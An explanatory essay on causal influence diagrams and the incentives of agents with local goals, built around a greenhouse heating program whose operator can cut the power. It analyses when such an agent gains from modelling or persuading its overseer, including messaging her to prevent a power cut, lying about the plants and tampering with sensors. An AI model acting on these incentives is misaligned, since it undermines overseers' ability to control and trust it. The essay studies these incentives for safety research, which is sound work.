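# What agents with local goals want to know about the outside world, and whether it leads them to control it

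## What is a local goal, and why would its owner care about the outside?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to score as high as it can on some measure, called its utility. Utility may depend on the whole world, but for an agent with a local goal it depends only on what happens inside one bounded part of the world, such as a building or a closed-off computer.

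Suppose a program controls the heater in a greenhouse. At dusk it sets the heater for the night, and in the morning its operator scores it on how much the plants grew. The electricity bill and next week's harvest don't count, but frost and the operator, both outside the greenhouse, can affect the score a good deal. The plants need a lot of heat in a hard frost, but the same heat on a mild night dries them out and slows their growth. The operator sometimes cuts the power at midnight. If a cut is coming, the program does better to heat hard in the early evening and let the building hold the warmth. The program can't change the weather, but it might be able to influence the operator. If it can send messages, it could ask her to wait, or tell her something false about the plants.

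An agent's *domain* is the part of the world on which its utility depends. For the greenhouse program, that is the heater, the air under the glass and the plants. A *local goal* is a utility function that depends only on variables inside the domain. Every other variable is an *outside variable*, whether or not it affects the domain, so the frost and the football results are both outside variables. A *boundary variable* is one through which the outside acts directly on the domain. The greenhouse's two boundary variables are the frost at the wall and the electricity supply at the meter. The operator is an *overseer*, a person or process that can inspect, score, correct or shut down the agent. Words like "care" and "want" refer here to the utility function and the actions that raise it, and don't imply feelings.

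A local goal limits what an agent values, but things outside the goal can still affect what it values. For example, cold air from outside gets through the glass even if the agent's utility function covers only what is inside.

The forum essay *Locality of goals* draws the same distinction between valuing and modelling. It measures a goal's locality by how far from the system one has to look to check whether the system has achieved it. Its example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a basic thermostat, whose goal concerns the state of its own sensor and not the heat of the room. The greenhouse program's goal reaches a little further, to the plants. If the program valued only the number on the growth sensor, its domain would be smaller, but the essay expects a different problem with such goals, since the easiest way to get a good number may be to tamper with the sensor. A commenter objected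 to measuring locality by distance, because a goal about "this room" stops being local if somebody moves the room across the continent. Defining the domain as a list of variables avoids that problem, though somebody then has to choose the right variables.

### Why anyone would want an agent to have one

Local goals have attracted interest as a way to give a capable agent no stake in the wider world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one version of the idea "domesticity". As Danaher's commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) explains it, nobody knows how to specify good behaviour for a very capable system in every situation, but it might be feasible to specify it for one narrow situation and motivate the system to stay within that. Danaher worries that the system's notion of a small and contained impact would have to match ours. Domesticity also differs from a local goal as defined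 above, because Bostrom wanted the system to confine its *actions*. A utility function that doesn't depend on the outside does not confine them. It gives the agent no intrinsic reason to interfere there, but also no reason to refrain if interfering helps inside.

Part of the appeal of local goals comes from a better-known proposal, an agent that cares only about the near future. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, uses the term "time-limited myopic" for an agent that gives future reward a weight of zero. If its task were to imitate a human, such an agent would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. A local goal limits what the agent cares about in space rather than time, so one might expect the agent to be just as indifferent to everything beyond that limit.

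The analogy is imperfect because next week cannot affect tonight's growth, whereas the outside can affect the domain while the agent is still working. An agent that puts no weight on next week therefore has no reason to forecast it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a cost that agents with many different goals would face, concedes that an agent with a short enough planning horizon never takes the override into account. The greenhouse program plans only one night ahead, but the midnight power cut falls within that night, so the program has reason to forecast it.

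To make an agent indifferent to the outside world, a design based on these ideas has to impose both limits at once. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) puts a learning agent in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. The agent maximises only the rewards of the current episode, which ends before the door can open, so anything it caused outside would come too late to affect those rewards. The local goal would not be enough without the walls, which stop influence from passing between the room and the outside until the rewards are settled. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent would still infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it. They claim that the agent has nothing to gain by acting on that world, though it may know a great deal about it.

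*Open Problems with Myopia*, the forum version of the essay on short-sighted agents, separates myopic *cognition* from myopic *training*, since a training process that rewards only the present step may still produce a system that plans ahead. The same distinction applies to goals limited in space. Scoring a program on one greenhouse does not ensure that it values only that greenhouse. The example assumes that the program values exactly what its operator scores. Whether real training would produce such a program is a separate and harder question.

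Nobody worries about a heating program that reads the weather forecast. It is more worrying if the program tries to work out when its operator intends to cut the power, because it would need the same information to change her intentions. Yet the program seeks both kinds of information because its score depends on things it does not value. Is wanting to know about the outside harmless, or is it a first step to controlling it?

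### The greenhouse as a diagram

To answer that, we need a way to write down which variables affect which, and what the agent can see. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) adapts influence diagrams, which had been used in decision analysis since the 1980s. In the adapted version, every arrow must stand for a causal effect.

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is something the agent chooses, a utility node is a quantity the agent tries to make large, and every other node is a chance node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, so intervening to change the first can change nodes downstream of it but none upstream. Arrows into a decision node are called *information links* and show what the agent observes before it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop.

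For the greenhouse, eight nodes are enough. The decision is *heating* and the utility is *growth*. The six chance nodes are *cold front*, *forecast*, *frost*, *plan* (what the operator intends to do about the power), *supply* (whether the power stays on all night) and *temperature* (inside, overnight). The arrows are these:

- cold front → forecast, and cold front → frost
- frost → temperature
- plan → supply → temperature
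- heating → temperature → growth
- forecast → heating, the only information link

At dusk, the program observes only the forecast, not the plan or the frost, which has yet to form. The diagram has no arrows from heating to frost, from heating to plan, or from cold front to plan. Leaving out the last arrow assumes that the operator does not time her power cuts by the weather.

So far this is only a graph. It becomes a model once each node has a probability distribution given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The decision is the exception, and the agent fills that gap with a *policy*: a rule, written $\pi(h \mid f)$, that gives the probability of each heater setting $h$ for each forecast $f$. Using initials for the other nodes (with $w$ for frost and $s$ for supply), the probability of any complete course of the night is a product with one factor per node:

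$$P(c)\,P(f\mid c)\,P(w\mid c)\,P(p)\,P(s\mid p)\,\pi(h\mid f)\,P(t\mid w,s,h)\,P(g\mid t)$$

The *expected utility* of a policy, $V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$, is the average growth it yields over all those possible nights. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

The last factor makes the goal local. Growth depends on temperature alone, so two nights with the same temperature under the glass are equally good for the program, whatever happened outside. But temperature itself depends on frost and supply, through the factor $P(t\mid w,s,h)$. A policy that is best on average must therefore suit the likely values of frost and supply, even though neither is part of the program's goal.

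Everitt and colleagues point out that, because the model fixes no probabilities for the decision, one can add or remove an information link without changing any other number. A greenhouse program that sees the plan and one that does not can therefore face exactly the same nights, and any difference between their best achievable scores comes from the link.

Cohen and colleagues warn that reassuring features in a diagram of this kind do not by themselves guarantee that the agent will behave well. The agent acts on a model of the world that it has to learn, and that model may contain arrows that the true diagram lacks.

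### What one variable can reveal about another

What the program already knows determines whether it can learn anything about the frost from the forecast, or about the operator from the frost. The test for this is *d-separation*, which traces paths between nodes. A path is a series of arrows connecting two nodes, and the arrows can point in any direction. Information passes along a path only if no three consecutive nodes block it, and three consecutive nodes can be connected in one of three ways.

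A chain is the simplest. In plan → supply → temperature, knowing the operator's plan helps to predict how warm the greenhouse will be. Observing the middle of a chain blocks it. If the program already knows that the power will stay on all night, learning the plan doesn't improve the prediction, because the plan affects the temperature only through the supply.

The forecast and the frost form a fork: forecast ← cold front → frost. Neither causes the other, but the forecast is informative about the frost because the cold front causes both. Here too, observing the middle node blocks the path, so a program with certain information about the cold front could ignore the forecast.

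Colliders work the other way round. In frost → temperature ← supply, two arrows meet head to head. Frost and the power supply are unrelated, so the program can't learn about one from the other, and the path is blocked when nothing is observed. Now suppose the program finds that the greenhouse is cold although it set the heater high. Either frost or a power cut would explain that. If the program then learns that there was no frost, a power cut becomes much more likely. Observing the middle of a collider *opens* the path, and so does observing something downstream of it, such as stunted plants. A program with no sensor outside the greenhouse could learn its operator's habits this way, from its own thermometer and a record of the weather.

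Two variables are *d-separated*, or *screened off* from each other, when what the agent already observes blocks every path between them. Learning one then gives the agent no further information about the other, whatever the probabilities in the model. If the variables are not d-separated, one is informative about the other under some probabilities, but not necessarily the actual ones. The graph alone therefore cannot show that the connection between them is significant.

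### Which way influence runs

When an arrow links two variables in a causal diagram, each is evidence about the other, but influence runs only in the arrow's direction. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with rain in a series of posts on causal models and AI safety. Rain and wet ground are evidence of each other, but hosing down the ground does not change the weather. A variable can influence only those it reaches by a *directed path*, a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The greenhouse program's decision has a directed path to growth (heating → temperature → growth), but none to frost and, in the diagram as it stands, none to the operator's plan.

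A message line changes the second of these facts. The program then decides what to write to the operator as well as how to set the heater, so the diagram gains one arrow, from the decision to the plan. This creates a new directed path, decision → plan → supply → temperature → growth. Because the diagram cannot contain loops, the program cannot observe a plan before making a decision that affects it. For the program to both learn the plan and try to change it, the plan node must be split in two, one for what the operator intends at dusk and another for what she intends after reading the message.

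## How is wanting to know told apart from wanting to control?

Decision analysts distinguish wanting to know from wanting to control by putting a price on each. The *value of information*, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966, is the most a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal a variable before she decides. The *value of control* is the most she should pay someone to set the variable as she likes. Shachter and Heckerman imagine this person as a wizard in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*.

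In the greenhouse example, we can put one value on knowing whether there will be frost and another on controlling it. For now, we leave out the forecast and the power cuts, and assume the heater is either on or off all night. The chance of frost is 0.3. With the heater on, growth is 8 whatever the weather. With the heater off, growth is 10 on a mild night and 0 on a frosty one.

If the program knows nothing more, leaving the heater off yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, so heating is better because it always yields 8. A program with perfect foresight would heat only on frosty nights and average 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. Knowing about the frost is therefore worth 9.4 − 8 = 1.4. If the program could prevent frost, it would leave the heater off and get 10 every night, so control of the frost would be worth 10 − 8 = 2.

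No arrow runs from the program's decision to the frost, so nothing it does can gain it that 2.0. Its *instrumental control incentive*, which counts only what the agent's own decision can affect, is therefore zero.

### The value of information

In a causal influence diagram, the value of information of a variable $X$ for a decision $D$ is

$$V^*_{X \to D} - V^*_{X \not\to D}$$

where $V^*$ is the expected utility of the best policy, with an information link from $X$ to $D$ in the first term and without one in the second.

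Information is worth something only if it can change the decision. In the frost example, switching the heater off is the better choice only when the chance of frost is below 0.2. Suppose a forecast is right nine times in ten, on frosty and mild nights alike. When it predicts a mild night, the chance of frost drops to about 0.05 and the program switches the heater off. The program's average score rises from 8 to 9.02, so the forecast is worth 1.02. Knowing for certain whether there will be frost would add only another 0.38. A forecast that is right six times in ten is still evidence about the frost, but it is worth nothing, because a prediction of a mild night lowers the chance only to 0.22 and the heater stays on.

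Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test that needs only the diagram:

1. Check that the decision does not affect $X$, then add the link $X \to D$.
2. Find the utilities downstream of $D$.
3. Treat the decision and the agent's other observations as known. $X$ can have value of information exactly when it is still d-connected to one of those utilities, meaning that the known variables do not screen it off.

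In symbols, the condition is

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

where $U^D$ stands for the utilities downstream of the decision and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ for everything the agent observes.

The test has to treat the decision as known because the added link creates a path $X \to D \to U$. If that path counted, any variable would pass. The restriction to downstream utilities rules out information that the agent can't act on. Suppose the operator also gave the program a bonus point for every mild night. News of a cold front would help predict the bonus, but the program couldn't affect it, so the bonus gives the program no reason to find out about the front.

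In the full greenhouse diagram, where the program observes only the forecast, frost passes the test through the path frost → temperature → growth. The operator's plan also passes, through the supply. The football results fail because no path connects them to growth. If the program could also observe the frost, the forecast and the cold front would both fail, since every path from them to growth would run through something it already observed.

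The agent may have no way of observing a variable that passes the test. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues say that in practice the agent may infer the variable from what it does see. It may also find a way of looking that the diagram left out, as in their example of a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

### The value of control

The wizard's power is to replace the rule by which a variable depends on its causes. If $g^X$ is the new rule for $X$, the value of control is

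$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} V^{\pi,\, g^X} - \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}$$

For the frost, the best rule is that it never forms, whatever the cold front does.

Setting a variable to a value is different from learning that it has that value. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with income tax. Being able to choose to pay no tax would make someone better off, but learning that she will pay none probably means she has lost her job. They also warn that the wizard must change the chosen variable directly, with no other effects along the way. The monkey's paw in the horror story breaks this condition, because it grants a man's wish for wealth through the death of his son. The 2.0 for the frost likewise holds only if whatever stops the frost does nothing else to the plants.

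The graphical test for value of control has two steps. The first is to delete the information links from any observations that fail the information test, since an optimal policy can ignore those observations. The second is to look for a directed path from the variable to a utility. If there is one, the variable can have value of control.

That path may run through the decision itself, in which case control helps by making the decision better informed. Shachter and Heckerman describe a firm that orders stock according to a forecast of demand. Making the forecast more accurate would improve profits, but fixing it at "highest demand" would not, because the forecast would then carry no information about real demand.

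An agent can benefit from knowing a variable without benefiting from controlling it, and vice versa. Everitt and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a hypothetical program that aims to make a user fitter by recommending how many calories to eat. The program can see the step count from the user's fitness tracker, but not how much he exercises.

The user's dirty gym clothes are worth observing. Exercise dirties them, so they are evidence of activity that the tracker may have missed, especially if he doesn't wear it in the gym. But they are pointless to control, because dirtying them some other way would not make him fitter. In the diagram, exercise has an arrow to the clothes and a directed path to fitness, so there is an open path between clothes and fitness, but no directed path from one to the other.

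The tracker's designer is the opposite case, because the program would gain from influencing her but not from learning about her. The program knows the tracker's firmware completely, and the firmware screens her off, so information about her would add nothing. But a more skilful designer would have produced a better tracker, which would have led to a more accurate step count and better advice. The directed path runs from the designer through the firmware, the step count and the recommendation to the user's fitness.

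### From what would help to what the agent can do

Both values include things the agent has no way of getting. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program had no way to make that happen. A pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were beyond repair. To predict what an agent will do, they defined two narrower concepts, one for what the agent's decision responds to and one for what the agent uses its decision to influence.

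A *response incentive* is present on a variable when, under every optimal policy, forcing the variable to a different value while keeping the policy fixed would sometimes change the decision. This requires the diagram to have a directed path from the variable to the decision after the links from useless observations are removed. The greenhouse program can have a response incentive on the cold front, because the cold front changes the forecast and the forecast changes the heating. It can't have one on the frost, because preventing the frost after dusk without altering the forecast wouldn't change the heating.

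A response incentive therefore differs from value of information. Everitt, Carey and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender, in a world where race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades. The prediction responds to race through the school, although knowing an applicant's race would not improve the prediction once the university knows the school. If the university stops using the school, the prediction no longer responds to race, but knowing race would then improve it.

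Response incentives are sometimes exactly what a designer wants. An AI system that shuts down when told to must respond to its shutdown button.

An *instrumental control incentive* is present on a variable when the agent's decision can affect its utility by way of that variable. Two effects of the decision have to come apart for this definition to work, the effect through the variable and the effect through everything else. In their posts, Everitt and colleagues do this by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy influences the world only through $X$, and the other influences it in every other way. If the copy that works through $X$ makes a difference to utility, the incentive is present. Formally, there must be an alternative decision $d$ for which, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

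$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent has observed. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects.

In the simple frost example, the program's best choice is to heat, for a score of 8. Suppose the temperature alone were what it would have been with the heater off. Average growth would fall to 7, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on temperature. The frost would be the same with the heater on or off, so making the same substitution for frost leaves the score at 8. The graphical test follows the same logic and requires a directed path that starts at the decision and passes through $X$ to a utility:

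$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$$

An agent can affect a variable without having this incentive. Heating raises the electricity bill, perhaps under every optimal policy, but the bill does not affect growth, so the program has no reason to raise it or keep it down.

The table applies all four tests to the greenhouse diagram, leaving out the message line and adding nodes for the electricity bill and the football results.

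| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold front | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Forecast | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Frost | possible | possible | no | no |
| Operator's plan | possible | possible | no | no |
| Power supply | possible | possible | no | no |
| Temperature | not defined | possible | no | possible |
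| Electricity bill | not defined | no | no | no |
| Football results | no | no | no | no |

Value of control is possible for six of the eight variables, because it doesn't depend on what the agent can do. Everitt and colleagues compare such cases to wishing that gravity were weaker. They add that a diagram is usually an approximation, and that an agent may find a route its designers left out. For instance, the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. Value of control is therefore useful as a warning, because it identifies variables, such as the operator's plan, that the agent would gain from influencing if the diagram is missing a single arrow.

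### What a diagram can and cannot establish

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that all four tests are *sound* and *complete*. A test is sound if no choice of probabilities could create an incentive that the test rules out. It is complete if at least one choice of probabilities creates each incentive it doesn't rule out, which means that no sound test based only on the graph could rule out more.

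The test for an instrumental control incentive is sound because the incentive cannot arise when the test fails. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, changing the decision does not affect $X$, and if none leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ does not affect the utility. The test is also complete because, for any path that passes it, we can build a model in which the incentive is present. In this model, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are fixed at zero. The agent then gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, but the utility would fall to 0 if $X$ took the value it would have had under a choice of 0.

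Completeness is harder to prove for the value of information, because a variable can be evidence about the utility without ever changing the best choice, like the forecast that is right six times in ten. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct, for every graph that passes the test, a case in which the information changes the choice. They describe their proof as the first correct one.

A "possible" in the table means that the diagram allows an incentive, which may be weak or absent under the actual probabilities. If the chance of frost were 0.001 instead of 0.3, the diagram would be the same, but perfect foresight would be worth 0.008 instead of 1.4. The 2019 paper acknowledges that its graphical tests can overestimate incentives. It suggests that the problem may be slight, because when a graph leaves two variables d-connected, almost all probability distributions make them dependent,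 and a similar result could probably be proved for incentives.

That looks too optimistic for the value of information, which can be exactly zero across a whole range of cases, not just by rare coincidence. If a heater can only be on or off, a forecast is worth nothing at any accuracy from 50 to about 63 per cent.

All four definitions also assume that the agent finds an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues say this is almost always unrealistic, but defend the assumption because agents get closer to optimal as they become more capable.

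### Why control needs causal arrows and information does not

Two diagrams can give the same probability to every outcome but show different causes. In the greenhouse example, we could reverse the arrow from cold front to forecast. With suitable probabilities, the new diagram would give each combination of forecast, cold front and frost the same probability as the original did, whatever policy the program followed.

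The value of information would not change, because it is the difference between the best scores with and without a link, and those scores depend only on how likely each outcome is under each policy. The graphical test also gives the same answer, because information can pass along an arrow in either direction.

The incentives that involve influence do change. The altered diagram contains the directed path forecast → cold front → frost → temperature → growth, which, taken literally, means that changing the forecast could prevent frost. The diagram also no longer has a path from the cold front to the heating, so the response incentive on the cold front disappears.

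Everitt and colleagues use pairs of diagrams like this to argue that every arrow must be causal for a diagram to correctly show response incentives, value of control or instrumental control incentives. In one pair, a variable affects utility, but a diagram that omits the arrow for this effect fits the probabilities equally well. Only the diagram with the arrow shows the incentive to control the variable. Both would satisfy Shachter and Heckerman's older definition of a causal influence diagram, which restricts only how the effects of decisions spread.

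An agent could learn from records of past nights that a forecast is worth reading, but it could not learn from those records alone what would happen if somebody changed the forecast.

### Why the two incentives never fall on the same variable

The same variable can have both value of information and value of control. Frost, for example, is worth both knowing about and controlling. But a variable that has value of information cannot also have an instrumental control incentive, at least when there is only one decision.

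No variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive for the same decision. Measuring a variable's value of information requires adding a link from the variable to the decision. If the decision already affected the variable, that link would close a loop, which the diagram cannot contain, so value of information is defined only for variables that the decision does not affect. An instrumental control incentive requires a directed path from the decision to the variable, so it can exist only on variables that the decision does affect.

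With several decisions in sequence, the same variable can come after one decision and before the next. The information test has been fully proven only for cases where the agent remembers important past observations, as Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) explain in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*.

The separation follows from the definitions alone, but it is not reassuring, because it applies to variables and one person can account for several of them. Once the greenhouse program can send its operator a message, her plan at dusk comes before the program's decision, and whether she cuts the power at midnight comes after it. The plan can have value of information but no instrumental control incentive, and the power cut can have the reverse. In ordinary speech, we would call both an interest in what the operator is going to do.

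The program may also be able to learn in advance how the operator would react to each message. Her possible reactions form what Shachter and Heckerman call a *mapping variable*, a full list of how one variable would respond to each setting of its causes. The decision changes which entry applies, but not the list itself. The program may therefore benefit from knowing how easily the operator can be persuaded before it writes to her.

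Knowing and controlling can also substitute for each other. In a version of the example without the frost, there is a 0.3 chance that the operator plans to cut the power. With ordinary heating, growth is 10 if the power stays on and 2 if she cuts it. With heavy heating early in the evening, growth is 7 either way. Sending her a message prevents a planned cut half the time and has no effect if she wasn't planning one.

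If the program can't see her plan, it does best by sending the message and heating as usual, which yields 8.8 on average. If the message had no effect on the power, the average would be 7.6, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on the power cut. Seeing her plan first would raise the average to 9.1, so the plan has a value of information of 0.3.

A program that saw the plan would have no incentive to control the power cut by persuading her. Whenever she planned a cut, it would heat early for a guaranteed 7, because sending the message and heating as usual would yield only 6 on average. But if the message always worked, the program could get 10 every night without knowing her plan, so it would have no reason to find out the plan.

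## Which outside variables does a local goal reward the agent for modelling?

A variable passes the information test if an open path connects it to the agent's utility, however many steps away it is and whether or not it lies inside the agent's domain. A program that values only the state of its plants tonight can therefore gain from knowing about a storm hundreds of miles out at sea.

### How far upstream useful information reaches

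In the simple version of the greenhouse, the chance of frost is 0.3. Heating guarantees a growth of 8, while leaving the heater off gives 10 on a mild night and 0 on a frosty one. We can add two earlier causes of frost, a storm at sea and a cold front. Half of all nights follow a storm. The chance of a front is 0.6 after a storm and 1 in 15 otherwise, and the chance of frost is 0.8 with a front and 0.05 without one.

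If the program learns that there was no storm, the chance of frost falls to 0.1, so it switches the heater off. Knowing about the storm every night would raise its average score from 8 to 8.5, knowing about the front would raise it to 9, and knowing about the frost itself would raise it to 9.4. Knowing about the storm is worth less than knowing about the frost only because a storm does not always bring frost. If it did, and frost never came without a storm, knowing about either would be worth the same, even though the storm is much further from the domain.

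Once the program knows whether frost will reach the wall, it gains nothing by also learning about the storm or the front. The same holds for other agents with local goals, because an agent's utility lies inside its domain and any path to it from an outside variable must cross the border. If the arrow that crosses the border points inwards, it starts at a boundary variable, and observing that variable blocks the path. The arrow can point outwards only if something inside has affected something outside, as when the operator's notes record how the plants looked at noon. If nothing inside has had such an effect, an agent that observes every boundary variable before it decides gains nothing by observing any other outside variable.

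The condition covers *every* boundary variable. Suppose, contrary to the original diagram, that the operator tends to cut the power when a cold front is coming. A program that knows about the frost but not the power supply would still benefit from knowing whether a front is coming, because that is evidence about whether the power will be cut.

The program must also know the boundary variables early enough to act on them. At dusk the frost has not yet formed, so the program cannot observe it and has to rely on earlier causes, such as the regional weather. Even if it could reset the heater every hour, a wall sensor would measure only the current frost, so the regional weather would still help it plan for the frost at 3 a.m.

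### Evidence that has no effect on the greenhouse

An outside variable can be worth knowing even if it doesn't affect the domain. The cold front that brings frost to the greenhouse also lowers the reading on a neighbour's thermometer, so the program would benefit from seeing that reading.

The operator's calendar is similar. In the earlier power-cut example, but without the messages, there is a 0.3 chance that she plans a cut. Ordinary heating gives a growth of 10, or 2 if the power goes off, and heating early gives 7 either way. The program averages 7.6 without access to her plan and 9.1 with it. If she writes two thirds of her planned cuts in her calendar and never makes a false entry, a program that can read the calendar will heat early whenever it finds an entry and average 8.6. Reading the calendar raises the average by 1.0, two thirds of the 1.5 gained from access to the plan itself.

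Observing more can also make further variables worth knowing. Suppose the greenhouse's electricity meter shows a warning light at dusk if the operator has scheduled a power cut or if a nearby sawmill is drawing a lot of current. The sawmill has no effect on the greenhouse, and without the light the program would gain nothing from knowing whether it is running. But the light is a collider, meaning a common effect of the scheduled cut and the sawmill. Once the program has seen the light come on, it would gain from knowing whether the sawmill is running, because if so, the light is weaker evidence of a cut. If the program already knew for certain whether the power would stay on, neither the light nor the sawmill would be worth knowing about.

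### When is an overseer worth modelling?

An overseer may supply an agent's inputs, score its results or be able to stop its work. In each case, the information test shows when knowing about her would help the agent.

Suppose the operator copies the forecast into the program by hand. What the program reads then depends on both the weather and how careful she is. Her carefulness has nothing to do with frost, but knowing about it would help the program judge how far to trust the forecast. If the program received the forecast directly from the weather service, knowing how careful she is wouldn't help.

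Scoring is different, because the program in the example values growth, not the score. Its operator marks the plants in the morning, and her strictness does not affect how much they grew. Knowing how strict she is can still help if the program uses earlier scores to work out how the plants respond to heat, since a low mark might mean either poor growth or harsh marking. A program that valued the score itself would have a more direct reason to model her. The score would then be part of its domain, and her preferences would be a boundary variable. Knowing that she preferred bushy plants to tall ones could change how the program heated the greenhouse, but knowing that she simply took a point off every result would not.

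The operator can stop the program's work by cutting the power. If she announces at dusk when she will do so, and the announcement is certain to hold, the program knows all it needs to know about the power supply. Learning her reasons, mood or calendar would then give it no further information about tonight's growth. If she announces nothing, all of these may be valuable. This conclusion is derived from the test of Everitt and colleagues, not from an experiment, and it has several limits.

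The value of knowing her true intentions depends first on how sure the program is of the announcement. Suppose she says the power will stay on, but there is a 5 per cent chance that she will cut it. The program chooses ordinary heating and averages 9.6. If it knew what she would do, it would average 9.85, so knowing is worth 0.25. In this example, each extra percentage point of doubt adds 0.05 to that value, until the doubt reaches 37.5 per cent and the program would heat early anyway. For the supply to be certain, the program must also be unable to change her mind. Otherwise the supply would depend on the program's decision and would not be settled at dusk.

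Her thoughts may also matter for reasons unrelated to the power. Suppose she leaves a note saying that the plants look unhealthy. The note depends on both the plants' condition and how anxious she is, so knowing whether she worries too easily would help the program interpret it. The certain announcement does not remove this reason to model her thoughts, because it gives no information about the plants.

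The overseer's announcement may not cover every decision the program still has to make. If it fixes the supply only until midnight and the program can adjust the heater again afterwards, the program still benefits from knowing what she intends for the early morning. To give the program no reason to study her, the overseer would have to announce all her later interventions too, and keep to them.

### When the agent decides more than once

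The test so far applies to a single decision. With several, information may be useful only because an earlier decision passes it on to a later one. To handle this, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, apply the test to each information link in turn and delete any link that fails. Deleting one link can make another useless, so they repeat the process until every remaining link passes. The order of deletion does not affect the result.

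Suppose the greenhouse program reads a barometer at noon and writes a line in its log. At midnight it reads the log, checks the frost at the wall and sets the heater. The log adds nothing at midnight because the program can see the frost directly, even though air pressure is evidence of frost and the log can affect the heating. We can therefore remove the link from the log to the heating decision. The log entry then has no effect on growth, so we can also remove the link from the barometer to the entry.

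Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that it is sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is also complete for links from chance nodes. The basic construction is a matching game in which the agent gets 1 if its decision matches a fair coin toss and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that sees the coin always gets 1, while an agent that doesn't see it gets 0.5 on average, so seeing the coin raises the expected score by 0.5.

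With two decisions, this game no longer shows that the agent needs the information at the first one. If the coin is also visible at the second decision, the agent can match it then. The proof therefore adds a second task. The first decision determines which digit of a random string is visible at the second, where the agent must report that digit and its position. The agent can get full marks on both tasks only if the first decision matched the coin.

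The proof requires the diagram to be *soluble*, which means that the agent can choose the best rule for each decision, in some order, without knowing the rules it followed for earlier ones. Agents that remember all their past observations and decisions always meet this condition, and so do some that forget. The result does not cover the value of remembering a past decision, because an agent that always makes the same choice doesn't need to look it up.

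Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their result to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a human at every step. The system can ignore these suggestions, but they can still be valuable because they are evidence about what earns reward. An agent with a local goal can likewise have reason to pay attention to its overseer's instructions, even if it doesn't care about her wishes in themselves.

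Less is known about diagrams that are not soluble. For example, one controller might see the forecast and set the heater at dusk, and a second might take over at midnight and see only the setting. The setting then carries information about the weather, but how to interpret it depends on the first controller's rule. Carey and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the first decision can see a coin and the second can see only the first decision. If the second must match the coin, seeing the first decision raises the best possible average score from 0.5 to 1. A more powerful test, which Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020, can detect some useless observations in such diagrams. Carey and colleagues proved that one of the test's conditions is necessary for a wide class of these diagrams, but as of 2024 it was unknown whether the whole test was complete.

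### What a competent agent must have learned

An agent may have reason to know something and still fail to learn it. Another group of results therefore shows what an agent must have learned to perform as well as it does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment that can change. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as making every night five degrees colder, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

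If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of its utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an experimenter can freeze the greenhouse wall with probability $q$, whatever the weather, and tells the program the value of $q$. After a mild forecast, the program leaves the heater off while the total chance of frost is below 0.2. If it switches the heater on once $q$ reaches about 0.16, it must be treating the natural chance of frost after that forecast as about 0.05. Similar experiments on other variables show how those variables are connected.

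This theorem applies to some variables outside the domain. The cold front, the storm and the operator's plan all affect growth, so a program that met the theorem's conditions would have to have learned about all of them. But the conditions are demanding, because the program would have to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including the operator's habits and the paths of storms. A program that does well only on ordinary nights might need to learn much less. The theorem also doesn't cover an unused thermometer next door, because its reading is evidence about the frost but doesn't affect growth.

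The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. The greenhouse diagram violates this assumption because heating affects growth through temperature. We can fix the diagram by removing temperature and making growth depend directly on the heater, the frost and the supply. This fix would not work if the program could message the operator, since its decision would then change her plan. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such cases but did not prove it.

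If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate. For small shortfalls in utility, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent observes the full state of an environment and must be able to achieve many different sequences of subgoals. The environment has finitely many states, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A greenhouse in which plants can die would break the last condition.

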